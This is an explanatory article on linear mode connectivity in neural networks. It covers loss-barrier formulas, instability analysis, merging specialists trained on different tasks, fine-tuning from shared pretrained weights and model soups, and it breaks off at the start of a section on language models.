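# Linear mode connectivity of fine-tuned networks, and why models trained on disjoint tasks often fail to connect

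## What it means for two networks to be linearly connected

Two trained neural networks with the same architecture have linear mode connectivity if every network on the straight line between them, meaning every weighted average of their weights, performs about as well as they do. A "mode" in this literature is a set of trained weights with low loss. Linear connectivity matters to anyone who wants to merge separately trained networks without further training, and to researchers who study the shape of the space in which training takes place.

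The weights of a network are the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. A small image classifier may have a few hundred thousand of them, and a language model such as Llama 3 8B has eight billion. A network's full list of weights can be treated as the coordinates of a single point, so we can speak of the distance or the line between two networks. The loss measures how badly a network does on a dataset. For classifiers it is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, averaged over examples. A classifier that gives every right answer a probability of 1 has a loss of 0, and one that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of ln 10, about 2.3. The error rate is the share of examples the network gets wrong.

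Training usually begins from random weights. At each step, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights slightly to lower the loss on a small batch of examples. The batches come in random order, and images are often randomly cropped or flipped. This randomness is called SGD noise, and it causes two runs that start from identical weights to end at different ones. Pretraining is a long training run on a large, general dataset. Fine-tuning is a shorter run that starts from the pretrained weights and adapts them to a narrower task. A specialist is a network trained or fine-tuned for only one task.

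Linear interpolation builds a new network from two trained ones, W₁ and W₂, by averaging each weight with its counterpart:

W(α) = α·W₁ + (1 − α)·W₂, with α between 0 and 1

At α = ½, this is the average of the two networks' weights. The averaged network is not guaranteed to perform well, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. For example, suppose a toy network has one input x and two weights, u and v, and its output is v·u·x. The weights (2, ½) and (½, 2) both give the output x, but their average, (1¼, 1¼), gives about 1.56x.

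### Two formulas for the barrier

The loss barrier is the size of the bump that the loss goes over on the way from one network to the other. Two formulas for it are in common use. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, took the highest error rate anywhere on the line and subtracted the mean error rate of the two endpoints:

barrier = max over α of E(W(α)) − ½·[E(W₁) + E(W₂)]

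"Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" uses the error barrier for instability analysis, which tests whether SGD noise alone can send two copies of one network to solutions that are not linearly connected. The paper evaluates the error at 30 evenly spaced values of the interpolation weight α and counts a pair as linearly mode connected when the barrier is close to zero, in practice below 2%. That margin allows for noise and matches the small rises in error that earlier researchers had accepted on curved paths.

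Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, who were asking whether reordering the hidden neurons of one network can remove barriers, changed the baseline. Plot the loss against α and draw a straight chord between the two endpoint losses. Their barrier is the greatest height of the loss curve above that chord:

barrier = max over α of { L(W(α)) − [α·L(W₁) + (1 − α)·L(W₂)] }

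The two formulas agree when the endpoints have the same loss. Suppose one network has a loss of 0.1, the other has a loss of 0.5, and the loss rises evenly between them. The highest loss on the line is then 0.5, at the worse endpoint. The formula of Frankle and colleagues subtracts the endpoints' mean loss and gives 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, while the chord formula gives 0. Entezari and colleagues prefer the chord formula for this reason. It seems odd to report a barrier when the loss only rises steadily from one network to the other. Neither formula can give a negative number, since the line includes its endpoints.

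Whether two networks count as connected can depend on how the barrier is measured. Frankle and colleagues examined pairs of Inception-v3 image classifiers that shared the early part of their training. When the shared part was long enough, the pairs met the 2% margin on test error, but they never met it on training error at any branching point tested. Many researchers also measure only the midpoint instead of searching over α. Entezari and colleagues found that this shortcut changed the barrier by less than 0.0001 in their own networks. Their pairs were trained on the same data, though, and the shortcut may not work for networks trained on different tasks, because the loss along the path between them can be lopsided.

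### Straight lines and curved paths

The word "linear" is there because researchers first found a weaker kind of connection, along a curve. In 2018 two groups independently reported low-loss curves between separately trained image classifiers. In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) placed a series of intermediate networks along the straight line between two trained ones. They then used gradient descent to lower the loss of each intermediate network, following only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the path so that the networks did not slide towards its ends. They also respaced the networks evenly and inserted new ones wherever the loss between neighbours was higher than expected. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, the resulting paths had almost the same training loss as the endpoints,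 with a slight rise in test error.

In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) connected two trained networks with a curve that had only one bend. The curve was either two line segments that meet at a corner or a smooth Bezier curve. They kept the networks fixed as its ends and trained the position of the bend. At each training step, they picked a random point on the curve, measured the loss there and moved the bend to lower it. After training, loss and test error stayed nearly constant along the curve. On the straight line between endpoints of the same kind, test error on CIFAR-10 rose as high as 90% for VGG-16, which is the error rate of random guessing among ten classes, 80% for a 158-layer ResNet and 66% for a Wide ResNet.

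The toy network above behaves the same way. The straight line from (2, ½) to (½, 2) leaves the set of weights that compute x, while the curve v = 1/u joins the two points and stays in that set.

The 2018 evidence has turned out weaker than it looked. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, noticed that the training script released by Garipov and colleagues uses the same random seed by default, so two runs start from identical weights unless the user changes it. Two networks trained this way had layer-by-layer cosine similarities between 0.45 and 0.98, where 1 means the weights point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. With a changed seed, the similarities were close to zero, and the training loss on the learned curve between the two networks rose above 1.15. The method of Draxler and colleagues gave peak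 losses between 0.5 and 1.5 over four runs, in a setting where a trained network has a loss of about 0.01. Tian and colleagues then built a more reliable method, which moves a network towards its target a few layers at a time and retrains it briefly after each move. It kept the training loss below 0.006 along a whole path between two independently trained ResNet-18 networks. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, have since adapted the method to an image generator and to a model that matches pictures with captions. The original claim about curves therefore seems to hold, with better evidence than it first had.

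A curve is of little use for merging, however. Finding it requires a search using training data, and its existence is almost no evidence of how well the average of the two networks will perform. Frankle and colleagues expected curved paths to exist between all the networks they examined, including pairs whose average did no better than guessing. The straight line is a stricter test, and its midpoint is the average of the two networks. Sets of solutions that pass the test are often described as lying in one basin, a region of weight space in which averages of good networks are also good.

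### What changes with two tasks

So far both networks have been trained on the same task, so there has been one loss to plot along the line between them. If networks A and B specialize in different tasks, each point on that line has two losses, and there are at least three things one might measure.

Three quantities can be measured for specialists trained on two tasks, A and B. The first is the barrier on a single task's loss, such as task A's, along the line from specialist A to specialist B. Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020) plotted the losses of two tasks separately in this way in *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*. The second is the barrier on the mixed loss, which is the average of the two task losses at each point on the line. The third is the excess over the specialist, which is how much worse an averaged network does on a task than the network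 trained for that task.

These can give very different impressions of the same pair. Here is an invented example, in which the losses change smoothly between the points shown:

| | Specialist A | Midpoint | Specialist B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on task A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Loss on task B | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Mixed loss | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Each specialist does well on its own task and, if the tasks have ten classes each, about as well as guessing on the other. The mixed loss falls from 1.3 at either endpoint to 0.9 at the midpoint, so neither formula gives a barrier on it. But on each task, the loss at the midpoint is 0.9, which is 0.7 higher than the specialist's loss of 0.2.

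The choice of formula matters more here than it did with one dataset. The loss on task A, for example, rises along the whole path from 0.2 to 2.4, and at the midpoint it is 0.4 below the chord, so the chord formula gives a barrier of 0. The formula of Frankle and colleagues gives 2.4 − 1.3 = 1.1, all of which comes from specialist B's high loss on task A. Their formula gives a large barrier almost automatically when applied to one task's loss between two specialists. They designed it for pairs of networks that do the same job about equally well, where this problem does not arise.

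A little algebra connects the mixed loss to the excess. Let s be the average loss of the specialists on their own tasks (0.2 in the example) and o their average loss on each other's tasks (2.4). The mixed loss at the two ends then averages ½(s + o), and so

average excess at the midpoint = (mixed loss at the midpoint − mixed loss at the ends) + ½(o − s)

In the example this is 0.7 = −0.4 + 1.1. If the two tasks are the same, o equals s, the last term vanishes, and the excess is the rise in loss at the midpoint, so research on single datasets did not need the distinction. For unrelated tasks the last term is large. In the example, even a pair with a flat mixed loss would have an average excess of 1.1, half the gap in loss between a specialist and a guesser. With a true barrier the excess would be larger still. If the midpoint scored 2.0 on both tasks, the mixed loss would rise from 1.3 to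 2.0, and the averaged network would do worse over the two tasks together than either specialist alone.

Both patterns turn up in real networks. In *Toward Data Efficient Model Merging between Different Datasets without Performance Degradation*, Yamda, Yamashita and colleagues (2023) trained one network on handwritten digits and another on the same digits rotated by 90 degrees. On an equal mixture of upright and rotated digits, the two networks scored 55.58% and 57.61%, and their average scored 56.14%. That is less than half a point below the mean of the endpoints, well inside the 2% margin. But each network scores about 98% on the kind of digits it was trained on, and the average falls some 42 points short of that. They also split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 between two networks. Each scored a little over 48% on all ten classes, while their average scored 10%, the same as random guessing,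 which is a barrier under any definition. In both experiments the networks also started from different random weights, so we can't tell from these results how much of the loss in accuracy came from the difference in tasks.

Yamada and colleagues also trained one network on both sets of digits, and it reached 98.19% accuracy. Its weights are a joint solution, meaning they do well on both tasks. A single network of that size can therefore do both tasks, so the averaged network does worse than the specialists because averaging failed to find a joint solution, not because none exists.

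Papers use the term "loss barrier" differently. Yamada and colleagues use it for the mixed loss itself, so by their usage the example above has a barrier of 0.9 at the midpoint, although the mixed loss there is lower than at either end. They explain in an appendix that they were searching over reorderings of neurons, which leave the endpoint losses unchanged, so subtracting those losses would not change which reordering is best. Their definition works for ranking reorderings, but it does not show whether a barrier exists.

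### Output heads

Output heads are a practical obstacle to averaging specialists. A classifier's output head is its last layer, which turns the features computed by the earlier layers into one score per class. In the simplest case, it is a table of weights with one row per class. A head for ten digits has ten rows and a head for 102 kinds of flower has 102, so they have no matching entries to average.

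When two tasks have the same number of classes, we can average every layer of their networks, including the head, but the same label can still mean different things in each task. Yamada and colleagues averaged networks trained on digits and on Fashion-MNIST, which both have ten classes, even though label 0 stood for the digit zero in one dataset and a T-shirt in the other.

The usual solution is to average only the layers below the head, often called the backbone or encoder, and keep each task's head unchanged. *MOMA* (2024) describes this as the standard approach for tasks with different label sets. In *To Align or Not To Align*, Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026) averaged the backbones of 392 pairs of fine-tuned image classifiers with equal weights, then reattached each task's head before testing. *Layer-wise Model Merging for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Segmentation Tasks* (2024)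 applies the approach to image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. It covers networks whose heads differ in design as well as in the number of classes, and merges only the layers they share.

This also determines what the losses in a two-task comparison refer to. *Dual-Tuned Experts* (Georgakilas, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) defines the mixed loss along the line with the heads held fixed. At each α, the interpolated backbone feeds task A's head for the loss on task A and task B's head for the loss on task B. Specialist B's loss of 2.4 on task A in the example therefore comes from B's backbone with A's head, which were not trained together.

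A poor score at the midpoint can therefore come from the head as well as the backbone. Each head was trained on the features of one specialist, and the averaged backbone produces somewhat different ones. Georgakilas and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2, a pretrained image model, separately on eight tasks. With ordinary fine-tuning, the plain average of the eight backbones scored 29.53%. They then trained each head first, on the unmodified pretrained backbone, and froze it while the backbone trained. The average of these backbones scored 87.63%, although the specialists themselves had improved by less than two points. The researchers note that they compared complete systems, so the results cannot separate the effect of better-matched backbones from that of better heads.

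Separate heads also make the test easier in one respect, because the system must be told which task each input belongs to. Georgakilas and colleagues measured the effect of this information using CLIP, a model that builds its heads from text descriptions of the classes. An average of eight fine-tuned versions reached 65.78% accuracy when the task was known, and 60.55% when the merged network had to choose among the classes of all eight tasks.

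## How a shared start of training leads to connected solutions

There is usually a high barrier on the straight line between two separately trained image classifiers. The barrier can vanish if the two networks share the beginning of their training, and Frankle and colleagues measured how much they need to share. Their instability analysis goes as follows:

1. Train a network from random weights for k steps.
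2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, each with its own SGD noise.
4. Measure the error barrier between the finished copies, using 30 points on the line.

The network counts as stable at step k if the barrier is within the 2% margin. From then on, SGD noise still affects the final weights, but the possible end points are linearly connected. Frankle and colleagues averaged every result over nine combinations of initial weights and SGD noise.

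### How early networks become stable

At k = 0 the copies share only their random initial weights. Of the five standard networks in the study, only LeNet was stable at this point. LeNet has 266,000 weights and classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and its error rose by less than a percentage point along the line. For the other four networks, both training and test error rose to the level of random guessing. The number of weights can't be the whole explanation, since ResNet-20 has only 274,000 and was unstable.

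As k grew, the barrier shrank for all four, and on test error it fell below 2% long before the end of training. (An epoch is one pass through the training data, and ImageNet is a much larger photograph collection than CIFAR-10.)

| Network | Dataset | Stable from | Share of training | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
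| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |

These networks still had a lot to learn when they became stable. ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were closer to their initial weights than to their final ones. Two copies of ResNet-20 that split at step 2,000 ended up more than half as far apart as a network moves during its whole training, yet every network on the line between them reached full test accuracy. Linearly connected networks can still give different answers. Copies of the unpruned MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks disagreed on roughly the same number of test images whether they split early or late.

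Copies that split late have less training left in which to drift apart, and this alone might shrink the barrier. To check, Frankle and colleagues gave every copy the full number of training steps after the split, whatever the value of k, and restarted the learning rate schedule, which sets the step size at each stage. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment. The team ran this control only on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, so it is not direct evidence about the ImageNet networks, which became stable much later.

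Frankle and colleagues developed the test to explain why a method of pruning, or removing weights from a network, worked for small networks but failed for larger ones. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a freshly initialized network contains a small subnetwork that could reach full accuracy if trained alone. The usual way to find one is to train the network, delete the smallest 20% of its weights, reset the rest to their initial values, and repeat. When this method cut ResNet-20 to 16.8% of its weights, the pruned network was 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full one. The researchers found that such heavily pruned networks reached full accuracy only when they were stable to SGD noise. When they reset the remaining weights of ResNet-20 to their values at step 500 instead of step 0, the pruned network became stable, and its accuracy caught up with the full network's at about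 the same reset step.

### Training on separate samples of the same data

The first example of linear connection came a year earlier, in Nagarajan and Kolter's (2019) *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, a paper on why networks do well on data they were not trained on. Its main experiments trained networks with 1,024 neurons per layer on MNIST. The networks were fully connected, meaning every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer. In an appendix, Nagarajan and Kolter trained two networks from the same initial weights on two random draws of training data. Test error was the same all along the straight line between the two sets of trained weights. They describe the draws as independent, while Frankle and colleagues describe them as disjoint subsets of MNIST.

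Training on disjoint samples is not enough, by itself, to break the connection between two networks, so it alone does not explain why the average of two specialists works badly. As Frankle and colleagues describe it, the MNIST pair also trained on disjoint samples, and there was no barrier between the two networks. They did share their initial weights and their task, with the same ten digits, the same labels and the same kind of handwriting.

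It is unclear how far this extends beyond MNIST, since LeNet was stable on MNIST even without any shared training. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, tested harder cases. They split MNIST and CIFAR-10 into random halves with the same mix of labels and trained two copies of one initial network, one on each half. They matched the batches so that both copies saw the same labels at each step and only the images differed. With batches of 32 images, networks with one hidden layer stayed connected, if accuracy drops of up to 5% are allowed. Most of the deeper networks had barriers and large drops in accuracy.

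Larger batches or smaller learning rates shrank these barriers, and ResNets trained on halves of MNIST eventually became connected. Hepburn and colleagues explain this with an estimate of the scale of SGD noise:

g = ε(N/B − 1)

where ε is the learning rate, N the number of training examples and B the batch size. On their account, a different sample of data acts as one more source of noise in each update, and whatever reduces the noise also reduces its effect. This fits the MNIST result, and it fits the failures too. Their copies split at initialization, where most networks in the study by Frankle and colleagues failed even though both copies used the same training set.

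Hepburn and colleagues also tested halves that were less alike. Using settings under which ResNets were stable on balanced halves, they gave one half mostly images from the first five classes and the other mostly images from the last five. The ResNets lost their connection, while plain fully connected networks and the shallowest VGG network kept theirs. In another experiment, they trained two copies on satellite images taken at different wavelengths of light and tested them on both kinds. The barriers in the loss were small or close to zero, yet the interpolated networks lost up to 15% in average precision, a score for how well a network ranks the correct labels. This drop was larger when the wavelengths were further apart. A nearly flat loss curve therefore does not guarantee that the averaged network performs well, even when both copies start from the same weights.

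### Which ingredients break the connection

LeNet differs from ResNet-20 in several ways, so we can't tell from Frankle and colleagues' results which difference matters. In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) started from the simplest classifier and added one complication at a time. In every case they trained two copies that shared only their initial random weights and used different SGD noise.

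The experiments began with logistic regression, a classifier with no hidden layers. Its loss is convex in the weights, so the loss along a straight line between two points never rises above the linear interpolation of the losses at its ends. This rules out barriers, and none appeared. The next experiments used networks of up to eight layers with no non-linearity between them. With SGD, the barrier on test error stayed at or below 0.06% in every setting where training was stable. With Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, barriers were about 70% at eight layers.

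They then made the networks gradually less linear. Depth and non-linearity together enlarged the barriers, but a network with a single hidden layer stayed connected, and they used it as the base for their other tests. On this small network:

- Adam with a high learning rate produced a barrier of 2.86%. Adding a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first 5% of training, cut it to 0.23%.
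- Connecting each neuron to only a small patch of the image did no harm. Reusing the same weights at every patch, as convolutional networks do, weakened the connection, and so did an attention layer.
- Harder datasets gave larger barriers relative to the accuracy of the networks.

ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 combines depth, reused weights and harder data, which partly explains why it needs a shared start. However, the list of factors is not settled. Altıntaş and colleagues saw no significant effect from batch size or weight decay (a pull of all weights towards zero), but later experiments on ResNets, including those of Hepburn and colleagues on batch size, did find effects. The simpler networks may have been too stable for these settings to matter. The effect of warm-up is the more useful clue, because changing only the first 5% of training determined whether the finished networks were connected.

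### Why the early phase decides the outcome

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed SGD noise by training two copies of a network on the same batches in the same order, with the same crops and flips. They then made one tiny change to the weights of one copy at a chosen point in training. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start produced a large barrier between the copies at the end. Equally small changes made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect, and halfway through, only very large changes produced any barrier. Networks therefore amplify almost any disturbance early in training, including but not limited to SGD noise.

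The toy network from the previous section, whose output is v·u·x, shows how a shared start can lead to connected solutions. Suppose the input is always 1 and the loss is (uv − 1)². Every pair of weights with uv = 1 is a perfect solution, and these pairs form two separate branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. The gradient is zero at (0, 0). A copy that starts at (0.01, 0.01) trains towards (1, 1), while a copy that starts at (−0.01, −0.01) trains towards (−1, −1). The average of these two solutions is (0, 0), where the loss is 1. But if the copies split at (0.5, 0.5), training takes both towards (1, 1), and only a large disturbance could push one of them to the other branch.

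In the toy example, both branches compute the same function. To test whether something similar was true of their diverging ResNets, Kwok and colleagues reordered the neurons of one copy to match the other, but the barrier did not shrink. The last-layer features also differed. They conclude that the copies had probably learned different functions, although a better matching method might still find a reordering that works. Much about the instability is still unexplained. In a simple unstable system, the gap between two copies would grow exponentially, but here neither the distance nor the barrier did. The time networks took to become stable varied greatly with the task and the model, and some language models became less stable with more pretraining.

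Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, picture the same process as walking down a mountain with ridges at different heights. Two walkers who separate near the top may descend on opposite sides of a high ridge, while two who separate lower down have at most a small ridge between them. To test this, they split copies of ResNet-20 at the start and after 1, 2 and 15 epochs, and plotted the error between the copies throughout training. Copies split at the start had a wide ridge between them throughout. Copies split after an epoch or two went downhill together for a while before a lower ridge appeared between them, and copies split after 15 epochs had only a slight bump between them.

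They also derived an estimate of the barrier. It uses the Hessian, the matrix that records curvature, meaning how fast the loss rises when the weights move away from a minimum in each direction. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the loss at a small displacement δ is about L + ½δᵀHδ. If d is the difference between the two networks' weights, the midpoint is d/2 away from each of them. Estimating the loss there from both ends and averaging the two estimates gives

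barrier at the midpoint ≈ ⅛ · dᵀHd

where H is the mean of the two Hessians. The barrier grows with the square of the distance, but only distance in directions of high curvature costs much. That would explain how the stable copies in the study by Frankle and colleagues could be so far apart without a barrier, if they differed mostly in flat directions. The estimates came reasonably close to the measured barriers, even though the copies were further apart than such an approximation strictly allows. But the formula needs the finished networks as input. It can't tell us why copies that split late should differ mainly in flat directions, and Singh and colleagues leave open whether any measurement early in training could predict the final barrier.

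Another explanation relies on a finding by Fort and colleagues (2020), cited by Kwok and colleagues, that a linear model approximates training after the chaotic early phase. If a network's output were exactly linear in its weights, its cross-entropy loss would be convex, as in logistic regression, and no two copies could have a barrier between them. The approximation would account for stability after the early phase, but it does not explain why stability begins after 1.5% of training in one network and 20% in another.

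*Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (Paul, Larsen and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence about what a network has to learn in this phase. Paul and colleagues varied the data used in the first few hundred steps, then measured the barriers between copies. Training on only the easiest images for half the usual number of steps lowered the barriers about as much as training on all the data for the full number. This suggests that the early phase depends on simple patterns shared by many images, not on the details of particular examples. The evidence about connection is only partial because the networks were not yet fully stable at these points. The study was looking for good starting points for pruning, which come earlier in training than full stability.

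The most recent account, *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025), examines what keeps a network in its region once it is there. Di Carlo and colleagues repeated the splitting experiment with ResNet-20 and measured both loss and curvature along the line between the finished copies. The loss barrier disappeared as the copies split later, but a rise in curvature in the middle of the line persisted to later splitting points. A ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern.

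Di Carlo and colleagues argue that such a bump acts as a barrier for SGD, even where the loss is flat. A still ball on the floor of a valley that narrows in one direction feels no push along the floor. If the ball is constantly shaken, it keeps climbing the walls, and because steeper walls push back harder, it drifts towards the wider part. In their model, the shaking is SGD noise, with a strength T that grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size. If g is the steepness of the walls at a point along the floor, the ball behaves as if the floor had a height proportional to T·ln g. They call the resulting push an entropic force, a term from statistical physics.

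To test for it, they placed networks partway along low-loss curves between independently trained classifiers and continued training, regularly moving the networks back onto the curve. The networks drifted towards the ends, in one case even though the loss rose slightly on the way. The drift was faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as the theory predicts.

This helps to explain why two copies that already lie in one low-loss region do not move through it and meet. It does not explain how they came to be in the same region, because the barriers that separate early copies are in the loss itself. Di Carlo and colleagues therefore propose two phases, in which the loss determines the region early on and curvature later determines the position within it. The evidence for the second phase is indirect in one respect, because they measured the force only on curved paths between copies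 and measured only the curvature on the straight lines. They found the curved paths with the method of Draxler and colleagues, which left high losses in later tests by Tian and colleagues.

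## Fine-tuning runs that begin from the same pretrained network

Two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights share all of pretraining, a much longer start than the copies in the splitting experiments shared. But the copies of ResNet-20 kept training on the same task after the split, while a fine-tuned network moves to new data, usually with new labels and a new output head. So we can't tell from a network's stability on its pretraining task whether two runs will stay connected on another one.

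Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) tested this in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on four datasets, using 50,000 training images from each. One was CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays in which the network is trained to detect five conditions. The other three came from DomainNet, which has pictures of the same 345 kinds of object in different styles: photographs, clip art, and quick drawings by players of an online game (Quickdraw). For comparison, they trained the same architecture on each dataset from random weights, for the same number of epochs on DomainNet and twice as many on CheXpert.

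They then tested the networks on the straight line between pairs of finished runs. They generally found no barrier between two fine-tuned runs, but a clear one between two runs trained from scratch. Some of the networks between fine-tuned runs did slightly better than both endpoints.

The runs from scratch differed from the fine-tuned ones in two ways, since they had no pretraining and also began from different random weights. An appendix separates the two by training pairs from scratch with identical initial weights. The barriers became slightly smaller but were still large, so the fine-tuned runs' connectivity depended on the pretraining and not only on shared starting weights. Frankle and colleagues likewise found that, in every network larger than LeNet, identical random starting weights were not enough to connect the runs.

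On clip art, the fine-tuned network reached 74.32% accuracy and the one trained from scratch reached 57.91%. Fine-tuning also generally worked better with a smaller learning rate, which reduces SGD noise and so could explain part of the difference between the two kinds of run. On the X-rays, however, Neyshabur and colleagues trained from scratch at both a large and a small learning rate, and the pattern was largely the same.

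### How far apart the runs end up

Neyshabur and colleagues also measured Euclidean distances between the networks, each calculated as the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding weights. It is clear from the text that these distances compare parameters over the entire network, although they are labeled as distances between features in the table's caption.

| Dataset | Two fine-tuned runs | Two runs from scratch | Fine-tuned run and pretrained weights |
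|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 178 | 822 | 157 |
| Photographs | 193 | 815 | 165 |
| Quickdraw | 219 | 777 | 195 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 | 237 |

On clip art, the runs from scratch ended more than four times as far apart as the fine-tuned ones. But the runs from scratch began from different random weights, so part of the distance of 822 between them was there before training.

The table also gives a rough idea of the angle between the directions in which the runs moved. Suppose both clip art runs ended 157 from the pretrained weights. If they had moved in perpendicular directions, they would be 157 × √2, or about 222, apart. The measured distance is 178, so they moved partly in the same direction, with an angle of about 69 degrees between them.

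Small distances are the usual explanation for the missing barrier. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of merging methods, fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, so the network stays in the basin of the pretrained model. The survey also gives a bound on the damage from merging that tightens as the two networks get closer. This explanation fits the three DomainNet rows, but it fits the X-rays less well, because the pair trained from scratch was only 28% further apart than the fine-tuned pair and still had a barrier. This may be because the barrier depends on the direction of the difference between the two networks as well as its size, as the estimate of ⅛·dᵀHd from the previous section does.

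Neyshabur and colleagues also formally defined a basin as a convex set of weights (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) with two further properties. The loss inside the set stays, on average, within ε of its mean, and the loss just outside is, on average, at least 2ε above that mean. They found the edges by extending the line past the two fine-tuned networks until performance fell. For the photographs, the mean test error in the basin was 21.1% and ε was 0.38 percentage points. The fine-tuned networks lay close to the edge of the basin, which could explain why a point between them sometimes did better than either.

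### One set of labels, several kinds of picture

The three DomainNet datasets have the same 345 classes, so a network trained on one can be tested on another without changing its head. In an appendix, Neyshabur and colleagues interpolated between networks fine-tuned on different datasets. They tried five combinations, including clip art with photographs, tested on either, and clip art with Quickdraw, tested on photographs. Accuracy rose in the middle of the line between the fine-tuned networks instead of dropping into a barrier. They concluded that all the fine-tuned networks lay in one basin, whichever dataset they were fine-tuned on.

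This is the closest the study comes to merging specialists, and it shows that two runs can stay linearly connected even when their training data differ. But the two tasks used the same labels, which many pairs of tasks do not. A bird is in the same class whether it is photographed or drawn, so both networks were learning the same mapping from objects to labels, and the head's outputs meant the same thing in each. Training on disjoint sets of classes would be a harder test.

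Some later work treats the finding as a general law. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) states as a theorem that any two models fine-tuned from one checkpoint, possibly on different tasks, remain in the same basin, and deduces linear connectivity from this. But Neyshabur and colleagues had only experimental results, for one architecture and four image datasets. The deduction also assumes that the basin is approximately convex around the two networks, which is nearly the same as assuming the conclusion. *AlphaWiSE* (2026), a method for combining checkpoints, is more cautious. It requires only that the two networks have matching weights before it mixes them, and checks each pair separately for a barrier-free line, using 11 loss measurements. This caution is justified because some BERT models fine-tuned on the same task have turned out to be disconnected.

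### Model soups

If fine-tuned networks lie near the edge of a shared basin, averaging several of them should give a better network. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents a method based on this idea. Practitioners usually fine-tune a pretrained model many times with different settings, such as the learning rate, number of epochs and data augmentation, then keep only the run that does best on held-out data. A model soup instead averages the weights of several runs. It needs no extra training and takes no more compute to run than a single network.

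The simplest version, the uniform soup, averages all the runs. The greedy soup is more selective:

1. Sort the runs by accuracy on held-out data.
2. Start with the best run.
3. Try adding each remaining run to the average, in order.
4. Keep the run if held-out accuracy does not fall, and leave it out otherwise.

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet 72 times with randomly chosen settings, and the greedy soup kept five of those runs. They tested the results on ImageNet and on five collections of unusual images, such as sketches and photographs taken from odd angles. The table gives accuracy in percent. The ensemble in the last row averages the networks' outputs rather than their weights, so every network in it has to run on each image.

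| | ImageNet | Average of the five unusual collections |
|---|---|---|
| Best single run | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |

The greedy soup beat the best single run by about 0.7 points on ImageNet and by nearly three on the unusual images. With ALIGN, another model pretrained on images and captions, the greedy soup kept five of 12 runs and gained 0.5 points. The largest test used 58 fine-tuned versions of ViT-G, an image model pretrained on about three billion images. The soup combined 14 of them and reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time, compared with 90.72% for the best single run, chosen on held-out data. Gains were smaller for language models. With 32 runs per dataset, T5 rose from 78.3% to 79.1% on one test of textual inference, and BERT did not improve on two of the four datasets.

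The uniform soup did worse than the best single run on ImageNet, which is evidence that not all 72 runs shared one basin. Wortsman and colleagues found barriers between some of the fine-tuned networks, mainly those trained with high learning rates. These networks were also less accurate, so the greedy procedure left them out.

For pairs of fine-tuned models, Wortsman and colleagues compared the accuracy of the weight-averaged model with the mean accuracy of the two models. The gain from averaging was larger when the two runs had moved away from the pretrained weights in more nearly perpendicular directions. Runs with different settings differed more in direction than runs that differed only in their random seed.

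They also worked out when a soup should perform as well as an ensemble. This is useful because an ensemble usually beats its members, so a soup that matches it will too. For two networks with weights α and 1 − α, their approximation is

loss of soup − loss of ensemble ≈ ½·α(1 − α)·[ −c + β²·V ]

Here c is the curvature of the soup's loss along the line between the two networks. If the loss is bowl-shaped, c is positive and favours the soup. V measures how much the two networks' scores differ for the classes to which the soup assigns high probability, and β is the scaling factor that calibrates the soup's confidence. V favours the ensemble, but it is small when the two networks agree or when the soup is confident. The approximation predicted the measured differences well after excluding runs with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, which had moved far from the pretrained weights.

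### Language models

Language models differ from image classifiers in architecture and pretraining, so the results on images may not carry over. In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned pairs of copies of T5, a pretrained language model. They used MNLI, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, and ReCoRD, a reading comprehension test. In each experiment, the two copies differed in only one respect, and the researchers tested 24 points between them.

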